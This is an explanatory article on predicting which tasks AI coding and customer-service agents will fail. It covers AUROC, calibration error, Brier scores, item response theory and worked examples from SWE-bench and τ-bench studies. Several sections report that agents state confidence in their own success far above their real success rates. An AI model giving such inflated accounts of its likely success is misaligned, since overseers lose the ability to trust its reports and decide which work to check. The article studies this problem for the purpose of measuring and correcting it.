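# Predicting which tasks an AI agent will fail: AUROC, calibration and the evidence

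## What it means to predict an agent's failure

Agent failure prediction means estimating how likely an AI agent is to fail a particular task. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database. Developers usually summarize an agent's performance as its average success rate over a set of test tasks. Someone who wants to use the agent needs more than this average to decide which of its work to check.

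Suppose agents A and B each succeed on 900 tasks out of 1,000. Agent A fails almost exclusively on tasks that change the structure of a database. Its owner can give those 100 tasks to a person, accept the other 900 unchecked, and end up with hardly any errors. Nobody can tell beforehand which tasks agent B will fail. If its owner has a person check 100 tasks, they may as well be chosen at random, which catches about ten failures and misses about 90. To catch every failure, the owner has to have all 1,000 tasks checked, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

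Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, since both could score 90%. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that even 99% accuracy is not enough, at least where an agent works alone and mistakes are serious. In those cases they would want 99.9% to 99.999% before they stopped worrying about reliability. That range is their judgement, not a measurement, and the accuracy needed depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do.

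### Tasks, runs and labels

Much of the research uses software tasks, because tests can grade them automatically. A common source is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). In one example, a user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent gets this report and a copy of the code, and must edit the code to fix the crash without seeing the tests. A program then runs the tests that failed before the original human fix and passed after it (here, a check that kernS returns the right expression). It also runs tests that passed both before and after that fix, to check that the agent's edit hasn't broken something else. The agent succeeds only if both sets pass.

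A task consists of the report, the code and the tests. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first step to the final edit, though many papers call it a "trial", "trajectory" or "rollout". The outcome label is the pass or fail at the end. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model, meaning its prompts, its tools and the loop that feeds results back to it. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The scaffold can greatly change the results. OpenAI's 2024 post mentions that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of an easier version of the benchmark with one early scaffold and 28.3% with another, so a forecast for "GPT-4" without a named scaffold would have meant very little.

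The base rate is the share of runs in a set that succeed. It depends on both the agent and the tasks, and it can change quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Any predictor has to do better than forecasting the base rate for every task. Someone who forecasts a 90% chance of success for every one of agent A's tasks is well calibrated, because A succeeds 90% of the time, but cannot tell which tasks A will fail. The ability to rank successes above failures is called discrimination, and researchers mostly measure it with a statistic called AUROC.

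The label that records whether an agent passed or failed is sometimes unreliable. In another of OpenAI's examples, one task was based on a report that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a deprecation warning whose exact wording was not in the report, so an agent could fix the fault sensibly and still fail. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks, but it later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking exercise in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.

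Even a fair test may measure something narrower than what the user wants. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. A predictor trained on test results estimates the chance of passing the tests. If maintainers would reject half of the passing patches, "90% likely to succeed" greatly overstates the chance of a patch they would accept. A predictor might also look skilful because it has learned to spot tasks with unfair tests, which doesn't help with real work.

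### The same task can pass today and fail tomorrow

An agent that has solved a task once may fail it on the next try. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs of every task under each of twelve set-ups. Some of the variation they saw comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. Runs varied even at temperature zero, which should make the model deterministic, because small differences in floating-point arithmetic and in how servers batch requests still affected the output. Two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of their text, and the small early difference grows into a different approach to the problem.

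An agent running the model DeepSWE-preview on a scaffold called R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a first try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each run, it would solve about 88% of tasks at least once in five tries and only about 0.5% all five times. The real figures fall between these extremes, so tasks differ considerably in how hard they are for this agent, and chance also affects the outcome of many runs.

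Other studies also find that an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined ten attempts by each of two models at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. One model had both passes and fails on 40.6% of the tasks, and the other on 34.8%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several agents, and results varied on 18% of the tasks for the most consistent agent and 46% for the least consistent. On a larger set of 87 tasks, one agent passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. These counts probably understate the variation, because a task that an agent has a 90% chance of solving will show ten passes in ten attempts about 35% of the time and be counted as having no variation.

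Agent B's failures could therefore be hard to foresee for two reasons. There may be 100 tasks that B can never do, and nobody has yet noticed what they have in common. Better research would then make B's failures predictable, like A's. Or B may have a 90% chance of success on each task, in which case no method can give a better forecast than "90%" before a run begins.

### Where predictions come from, and when

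Researchers have tried to get predictions from the task, from the agent's own word, and from the record of the run.

The task itself is the earliest information available for predicting whether an agent will fail. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicts success on a coding task from the problem text, the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution, without running the agent on that task. Benchmark designers have a reference solution, but someone fixing a real bug does not. Ge and colleagues have the designers in mind, since running an agent on every draft task is expensive.

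Stated confidence is simpler to obtain because it only requires asking the model for the probability that it will succeed. The remaining approach uses a monitor, which is a program or a second model that reads a run in progress and estimates whether it will fail. A monitor may count steps, error messages and repeated actions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested probes, which are small statistical models that predict the outcome from the acting model's internal activations instead of its text.

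These methods overlap in time, because one can ask for an estimate at any point. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who wants an agent to repair a login service. The engineer gets an estimated chance of success of 72% before the work starts, 78% during it and 92% once the patch is ready, but the patch fails.

The engineer's options depend on when she gets the estimate. Before the run, she can choose a different model, give the job to a colleague, or set aside more computing time. During the run, she can stop the agent, restart it or step in herself, though she saves less the later she acts. After the run, the money is spent, but she can still decide whether to read the patch before it goes into the product. The evidence tends to improve as the run goes on, but by then she has fewer options. In *Last Step Matters*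 (2026), measures of an agent's uncertainty had limited power to predict failure mid-run and did better near the end, across 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Which task, and which run

Predicting failure can mean predicting which task an agent will fail or which run of a task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Someone who knows only those two rates can predict that every run of the easy task will pass and every run of the hard one will fail, and be right about 18 of the 20 runs. That is good forecasting by most standards, but it doesn't help someone watching the agent's seventh attempt at the easy task judge whether that attempt will fail.

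The two kinds of knowledge are useful for different decisions. Knowing which tasks are hard helps decide where to spend computation, which model to use, and whether to try a task at all. Deciding whether to stop a run halfway requires evidence from that run, because the task's difficulty should already have been considered before the run began.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives three unrelated reasons why an agent's confidence during a run might be higher in runs that succeed: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. Only the second reflects foresight about that particular attempt. A high benchmark score may come from any of the three, and finding out which requires comparing runs of the same task after the same number of steps.

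### Origins

The idea that a system should sometimes decline to answer is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest work on it. Chow studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Under Chow's rule, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls it, the classifier gives no answer when its probability for the likeliest category falls below a threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish refusals over ambiguous inputs from refusals over inputs unlike anything in the training data. El-Yaniv and Wiener preferred the name "selective classification" and described a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases that the classifier accepts, and risk, its average loss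 on those cases. For an agent, coverage becomes the share of tasks whose results the user accepts without review. At 90% coverage, agent A's risk is close to zero, while agent B's stays at 10% whichever tasks its owner accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to modern image recognition. On the ImageNet collection, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability an error rate of 2% if the network answered for almost 60% of the test images, where an answer counted as correct if any of its five guesses was right.

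Language models made it possible to ask a system to predict its own success. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before giving any particular answer. They measured the true value by sampling many answers to each question and taking the fraction that were right, so their target was already a rate rather than a yes or no. The models predicted well on the kinds of question they had trained on, but their probabilities were often badly off on new kinds. Kadavath and colleagues also worried that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether that model can answer it. When they compared two models of similar ability with different training text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. The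 study tested 2022 models that answered questions and wrote short programs without tools, so its numbers are not evidence about present-day agents.

Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". This is the probability that an agent with a given underlying model completes a task, given the information available at the time of the estimate, which may be the task description alone, half a run or a finished patch. The "I" is loose because, in their experiments, a separate agent makes the estimate. That agent has the same underlying model as the one doing the task but different instructions, so they measure how well a model can judge the work of another copy of itself.

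## How discrimination and calibration are measured

A forecast about an agent is a number between 0 and 1, and the run it refers to either succeeds or fails. With enough forecasts and outcomes, one can check whether successful runs got higher numbers than failed ones (discrimination) and whether the numbers match how often the agent really succeeds (calibration). The common measures are easiest to tell apart on one small set of results, so suppose an agent states its confidence on ten tasks, solves six and fails four:

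| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The average confidence is 0.745 and the agent solved 60% of the tasks. Its overconfidence, which is the difference between the two, is 0.145.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose the agent's owner picks a threshold, accepts the work on every task with a confidence at or above it, and reviews the rest. With a threshold of 0.9 she accepts four tasks, three of them successes and one a failure. Lowering the threshold lets in more of both:

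| Threshold | Tasks accepted | Share of the 6 successes accepted | Share of the 4 failures accepted | Failure rate among accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 83% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 100% | 75% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of successes accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of failures accepted (the false positive rate). It starts at the bottom left, where the owner accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where she accepts everything. A perfect predictor's curve would go straight up the left side, because she would accept all six successes before any failure. Guessing would, on average, produce the diagonal.

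AUROC is the area under this curve. If straight lines join the points, the first quarter of the width contributes 0.083 and the next quarter 0.146. The remaining half contributes 0.5, because all the successes have been counted by then and the curve stays at a height of 1. The total is 0.729.

More simply, the area is the chance that an agent's confidence is higher on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the medical version to radiologists who were using ROC curves to compare imaging methods. In their case, it is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious to the radiologist than a randomly chosen healthy one.

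The AUROC can also be computed by comparing each of the six successes with each of the four failures, which makes 24 pairs. The success at 0.95 outranks all four failures. Each of the two successes at 0.9 outranks three failures and ties with one. The success at 0.8 outranks two, ties with one and loses to one, and the successes at 0.7 and 0.6 each outrank two and lose to two. That makes 16 wins, 3 ties and 5 losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives 17.5 out of 24, or 0.73, the same as the area under the ROC curve. This is a pooled AUROC because all 24 pairs compare different tasks. A within-task AUROC compares only repeated runs of the same task.

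AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the agent halved every confidence, giving 0.45 instead of 0.9, for example, it would go from overconfident to underconfident by 0.23. The order within each pair would not change, so its AUROC would still be 0.73.

### Ties

A model asked for its confidence often gives a round number, so ties are common. The formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence. On the ten tasks, this gives 16/24, or 0.67 instead of 0.73. The difference can be much larger. An agent that reports 0.9 confidence on every task would score 0, the same as one that ranked every failure above every success. It should score 0.5, because identical confidences don't rank the tasks at all.

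Princeton's *Methodology*, the documentation for the evaluation framework behind the same study, gives a formula that awards half a point for each tie. The published scores seem to follow that formula. The lowest AUROC among the fifteen agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is 0.54, and agents that favour a few round numbers would probably fall well below that if ties counted for nothing. Recomputing AUROC from the formula in the paper would therefore probably give lower figures than the published ones.

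A coarse scale understates a predictor's skill, even when ties count for half a point. In an example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893. Fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings, to estimate the result on a finer scale, gave 0.911.

### Calibration and its error

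The owner can't tell from an AUROC of 0.73 whether to believe a stated confidence of 90%. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team whose agent reviews code changes and flags possible bugs. The team automatically blocks any change that the agent flags with more than 85% confidence. A month later, the team finds that flags at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time and that the rule has blocked dozens of sound changes.

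Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of such gaps. One sorts the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of tasks in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (tasks in bin ÷ all tasks) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

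In the example, the bin from 0.9 to 1 holds four tasks with an average confidence of 0.9125. Three of them succeeded, so the gap is 0.1625. The two tasks at 0.8 have a gap of 0.3, and the other four tasks are each alone in a bin. The ECE is 0.285.

The ECE is nearly twice the overconfidence of 0.145 because errors in opposite directions cancel in an overall average. The agent was underconfident on the tasks it rated 0.7 and 0.6, both of which it solved. Errors can also cancel within wide bins. With two bins, one below 0.5 and one from 0.5 upwards, the ECE also drops to 0.145.

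Narrow bins create a different problem by inflating ECE when they hold few tasks. A task alone in its bin with a confidence of 0.7 produces a gap of 0.3 if it succeeds and 0.7 if it fails, even when 0.7 was exactly the right forecast. On a few dozen tasks, ECE therefore tends to make an agent look worse calibrated than it is. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they come from the same bins and similar numbers of tasks.

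A more serious weakness of ECE for predicting failures is that an agent can get a perfect score by forecasting the base rate every time. An agent that forecasts the base rate of 0.6 for all ten tasks has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a different measure for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. In the example, the success at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while the failure at 0.9 adds 0.81, more than a third of it. The average over the ten tasks is 0.217. Forecasting the base rate of 0.6 for every task gives 0.24, so the agent's forecasts score only slightly better. Princeton subtracts the Brier score from one so that higher is better, which turns 0.217 into 0.783.

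The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. Suppose a task has a chance p of success and the forecaster says q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Her forecast affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 0.7, 0.25 if she says 0.9 and 0.30 if she says 1.

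Many reasonable-looking measures are not proper. If we averaged the plain differences instead of their squares, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would have an expected error of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1, so the measure would reward exaggeration. ECE isn't proper either, because a forecaster who knows exactly which tasks are hard can state the base rate every time without getting a worse score.

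The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, but one can separate them exactly by grouping tasks that got the same forecast:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its success rate, averaged over tasks. In the group at 0.9, two of the three tasks succeeded, so the gap is 0.233. Over all ten tasks, the calibration error is 0.101. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall base rate, also averaged over tasks. It is high when the forecasts sort tasks into groups that succeed at different rates, and here it is 0.123. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is the score from forecasting the base rate for every task. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.1006 − 0.1233 + 0.2400 = 0.2173.

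The agent therefore gained 0.123 by telling tasks apart and lost 0.101 through bad calibration. Both numbers are too high because there are only ten tasks, and a task alone in its group always has a success rate of 0% or 100%. Princeton splits the same score into two parts, calibration and refinement, where refinement is uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.117 here.

### Repairing calibration

Bad calibration is fairly easy to repair if the owner has a record of past runs. A common method is Platt scaling, which passes each stated confidence s through a fitted logistic curve:

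corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(as + b))

The numbers a and b are those that best fit the past outcomes. For the ten tasks, a is 5.34 and b is −3.53. A stated 0.95 becomes 0.82, 0.9 becomes 0.78, 0.8 becomes 0.68, 0.6 becomes 0.42 and 0.4 becomes 0.20. The average is now 0.6, so the overconfidence has gone, and the Brier score falls from 0.217 to 0.197. (Fitting and testing on the same tasks flatters the result. In practice one would fit the curve on some runs and test it on others.)

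The AUROC is still 0.73. The logistic curve rises throughout, so whichever of two tasks had the higher confidence before the correction still has it afterwards, and the failure at 0.9 still outranks three successes. This kind of correction can change the ranking only if a is negative, which reverses the order of every pair. That would help a predictor that ranked tasks backwards, turning an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, but it can't add information the forecasts lacked. Rabanser and colleagues describe a code-review agent whose recalibrated confidence is right on average but stays near 70% whether or not the bug it has flagged is real, so its users still can't tell which flags to trust.

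Calibration can also improve when the forecasts don't change. An agent that gives every task a 0.95 probability of success has an ECE of 0.45 if it solves half of them. If a better model in the same scaffold solves 90% with the same forecasts, the ECE drops to 0.05, but the AUROC stays at 0.5.

Something close to this may have happened on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 42.3% of the airline tasks and had a calibration score (one minus ECE) of 0.529, according to Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2, a newer model, solved 60.3% and had a calibration score of 0.728, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent on this benchmark. If these two were overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average stated confidence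 minus accuracy, which implies an average stated confidence of about 0.89 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.88 for GPT-5.2. The improvement in calibration would then come almost entirely from solving more tasks. The two AUROCs were 0.421 and 0.567, and with so few tasks, neither is clearly different from chance.

The Princeton tracker averages results from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by browsing the web, running code and reading files. One agent has an accuracy of 80.0%, a calibration score of 0.80, a reversed Brier score of 0.81 and an AUROC of 0.54. An agent with the same accuracy that always claimed to be certain of success would get 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50 on the last three measures. Another agent on the tracker also has an AUROC of 0.54, but its accuracy is 27.9% and its calibration score is 0.43.

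The reversed Brier score, which Princeton uses as its overall measure of predictability, has a similar problem, because the uncertainty term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The three most accurate agents on the tracker solve 79% to 80% of the tasks and have reversed Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. Each would have scored at least 0.83 by stating its base rate every time, although an agent doesn't normally know its base rate beforehand.

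Agents of different accuracy can be compared more fairly by dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty and subtracting the result from one. An agent that always states the base rate then scores 0, and one that forecasts perfectly scores 1. The agent in the ten-task example scores just under 0.1. It also helps to look at AUROC separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do. On GAIA, they found that recent models had become better calibrated but no better at telling which tasks they would fail.

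### What AUROC leaves out

Hanley and McNeil warned that AUROC measures only the potential to tell two groups apart. It doesn't account for how common each group is or how serious each kind of mistake is. A radiologist needs to know both before deciding whom to treat, and so does someone deciding which of an agent's results to check.

The base rate matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones. On a test set where half the runs fail, 89% of its alarms are correct. If a deployed agent fails in only 100 of 10,000 runs, the monitor raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 7% are correct. Its point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases. According to the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, a medical test's ROC curve likewise does not depend on how common the disease is, but prevalence strongly affects the chance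 that a patient who tests positive is ill.

Researchers who study rare outcomes therefore often use a precision–recall curve instead. When the aim is to catch failures, precision is the share of flagged tasks that fail, and recall is the share of failures that are flagged. In the example, flagging the two tasks below 0.6 gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Flagging the six tasks at or below 0.8 catches three failures, so precision falls to 50% and recall rises to 75%.

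The chance level for the area under a precision–recall curve is the failure rate, because flags raised at random have a precision equal to that rate. An area of 0.3 is a strong result if 1% of runs fail but worse than guessing if 40% do, so readers need the failure rate to interpret the area.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the average true positive rate over all possible false positive rates. These include rates at which the owner accepts nearly every task the agent will fail. Two predictors with the same AUROC can therefore suit quite different uses.

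Two predictors with the same AUROC can suit different needs. Suppose an agent succeeds on 900 tasks and fails on 100. One predictor ranks half the successes above every failure and orders the remaining tasks randomly below them. Its AUROC is 0.75, and the agent's owner can accept the top 450 tasks without accepting any failures. A second predictor, also with an AUROC of 0.75, ranks half the failures below every success and orders the remaining tasks randomly above them. The owner can now identify 50 failures without a false alarm, but the other 950 tasks include 50 more failures that the ranking can't distinguish from successes. She would want the first predictor if any unreviewed failure would be a disaster, and might prefer the second if she has time to check only 50 tasks.

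A risk–coverage curve shows such differences directly by plotting risk, the failure rate among accepted tasks, against coverage, the share of tasks accepted. In the ten-task example, risk is 0% at 10% coverage, 25% at 40%, 33% at 60%, 25% at 80%, and 40% when she accepts everything. A threshold of 0.6 is better than 0.9 because she accepts twice as many tasks at the same risk. The drop from 33% to 25% is probably luck with so few tasks, but an owner with hundreds of past runs could choose a threshold this way.

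Princeton summarizes the curve with one number, based on the area under it. Accepting the ten tasks in random order would give an average area of 0.40, and the best possible order, with all the failures last, would give 0.11. The agent's order gives 0.25, averaged over the possible orders of tied tasks. That is about halfway from random to perfect, so the risk–coverage score is 0.51.

None of these measures accounts for how bad a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues compare a file-management agent that sometimes misnames a folder with one that permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. If the failure at 0.9 in the example were a deletion and the failure at 0.4 a misnamed folder, an owner who accepts work scored above 0.8 would let the deletion through and catch the misnamed folder. If the failures were swapped, she would catch the deletion instead, which is a much better outcome, but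 every number in this section would be the same.

### How much of the score is luck

An AUROC from a few dozen tasks can be well off just because of which tasks happened to be in the set. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error that needs only the AUROC itself, A, and the numbers of successes and failures, n₁ and n₀:

standard error = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀) }

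Q₁ is the chance that two random successes both outrank a random failure, and Q₂ is the chance that one random success outranks two random failures. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) work well for a range of distributions. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

For an AUROC of 0.62 with 35 successes and 65 failures, the standard error is about 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.74, so the predictor could be fairly good or nearly useless. For an AUROC of 0.57 with 20 successes and 6 failures, the standard error is about 0.13 and the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83, which rules out very little. For the ten-task example, the standard error is 0.17 and the interval would run from 0.40 to 1.05. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, but the interval does because a symmetric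 interval is a poor approximation with so few tasks.

Anyone can apply the formula to a published AUROC without having the data. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, on forty sets of results from a program that predicts whether molecules bind to proteins. The two methods agreed closely, and the largest disagreements came from sets in which one group had only 8 or 16 members.

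Researchers who have the individual scores often use a bootstrap instead, drawing thousands of new samples from their results and recomputing the AUROC each time. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 32 possible and 32 impossible customer-service tasks and asked for the probability that each was possible. The AUROC was 0.631, with a bootstrap interval from 0.512 to 0.751. The formula gives 0.49 to 0.77 for the same figures, so only the bootstrap interval excludes 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance.

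Both methods can mislead when a benchmark runs each task several times. The formula assumes that every case is independent, and *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a review of medical studies, warns that it may understate the error when one patient contributes several lesions. The same problem can arise when one task contributes several runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks five times. If all 130 runs were independent, GPT-5.2's AUROC of 0.567 would have a standard error of about 0.05. If the five runs of a task always had the same outcome and confidence, there would be only 26 independent cases and the standard error would be about 0.12. The true figure is probably somewhere between, and the 95% interval includes 0.5 either way. A bootstrap can account for the dependence between runs if it redraws whole tasks, with all their runs, instead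 of single runs.

Showing that one predictor is better than another takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 requires 652 successes and 652 failures for each predictor, which is more tasks than SWE-bench Verified contains. This assumes the predictors are tested on separate sets of tasks. Testing both on the same tasks requires fewer, because a set that happens to be easy to predict raises both AUROCs.

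## Predicting failure from the task before any run

A forecast made before a run can draw on the task, records of earlier tests and any estimate the agent itself gives. Public leaderboards record which of several hundred agents passed which of several thousand tasks, and researchers fit statistical models to these records to forecast results that nobody has collected yet. A forecast at this stage can save the whole cost of a run. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

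### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Most of this work uses item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. IRT gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the agents are the candidates and the tasks are the questions. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, an agent of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty β with probability

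P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The model's predicted chance of success depends only on the gap between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if the task is one unit easier and 27% if it is one unit harder. Because the model estimates ability and difficulty together, an agent that attempted only hard tasks doesn't get a low ability estimate just because its pass rate is low.

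Ge and colleagues adapt θ to agents by making it the sum of the language model's ability and the scaffold's. On their scale, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.61 and GPT-4 has −2.60. Among tasks that at least one agent solved, the average difficulty is −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.91 on GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs run faster. In a scaffold with an ability of zero, Claude Opus 4.5 should solve a task of average difficulty 97% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 43% of the time on GSO. For GPT-4, the figures are 15% and 0.4%.

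*CWE-bench* (2026) fits the same model to 250 computer-security tasks, each of which every agent tried four times. The estimated success rates for three tiers of agents are 77%, 61% and 42% on the median task, and 55%, 37% and 21% on a task one unit harder. Even the strongest agent should fail 66 of the tasks more often than not (95% interval 48 to 78 tasks). Someone using that agent on similar tasks could reasonably give the hardest quarter to a person.

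The Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for all agents. Agent A, which fails almost only on tasks that change a database's structure, might violate this assumption, because those tasks may be easy for other agents. The model would then predict that A fails the tasks that are hard for agents in general, and miss A's actual failures.

### Estimating the difficulty of a task nobody has tried

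A new task has no record of passes and failures, so IRT alone can't give it a difficulty. Ge and colleagues get around this in two steps. They first fit the Rasch model to tasks that agents have already tried. They then describe each of those tasks with a list of numbers, f, and use ridge regression to find the weights w and constant b that minimize

sum over tasks of (β − w·f − b)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

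The first part rewards weights that reproduce the known difficulties. The second penalizes large weights, so that the regression doesn't fit accidental patterns when it has a few hundred tasks and a long list of numbers for each. The predicted difficulty of a new task is w·f + b, which goes into the Rasch formula with the agent's known ability.

The numbers come from language models and consist of an embedding and 15 ratings. An embedding is a long list of values that a model computes internally when it processes a text, here the task and its reference solution. For the ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 judges things such as how specific the error description is, how much debugging the task needs and whether the problem statement hints at the solution. GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates its size and how widely the fix is likely to spread.

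Ge and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the tasks and predicting every agent's result on them. With both sets of numbers, the AUROC was 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.763 on SWE-bench Pro, 0.787 on GSO and 0.792 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. They compared these scores with those of a baseline and an "oracle". The baseline gives an agent the same chance of success on every task, equal to its average success rate. The oracle is a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones.

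Much of the skill comes from material that only a benchmark's designers have. In a separate comparison that used ratings only, Ge and colleagues added one source of information at a time:

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate (baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
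| + state of the code | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The row for the state of the code applies to someone fixing a real bug, who has only the bug report and the code. On GSO, predictions from that row are no better than the baseline, probably because a GSO problem statement without its test script is little more than the name of the function to speed up. On Terminal-Bench, adding the tests and solution makes little difference. Ge and colleagues also gave the rating model the designers' label of "easy", "medium" or "hard" for each Terminal-Bench task, so some of the predictive skill there may come from the designers' judgment.

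Predictions get worse again when the new task comes from an unfamiliar source. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.72 to 0.74 for GSO, depending on which numbers they used. The baselines were 0.571 and 0.637, and the oracle was about 0.91 for both benchmarks. A company whose private code looks unlike the public benchmarks is in much the same position, but would also lack the tests and solutions that these predictions used.

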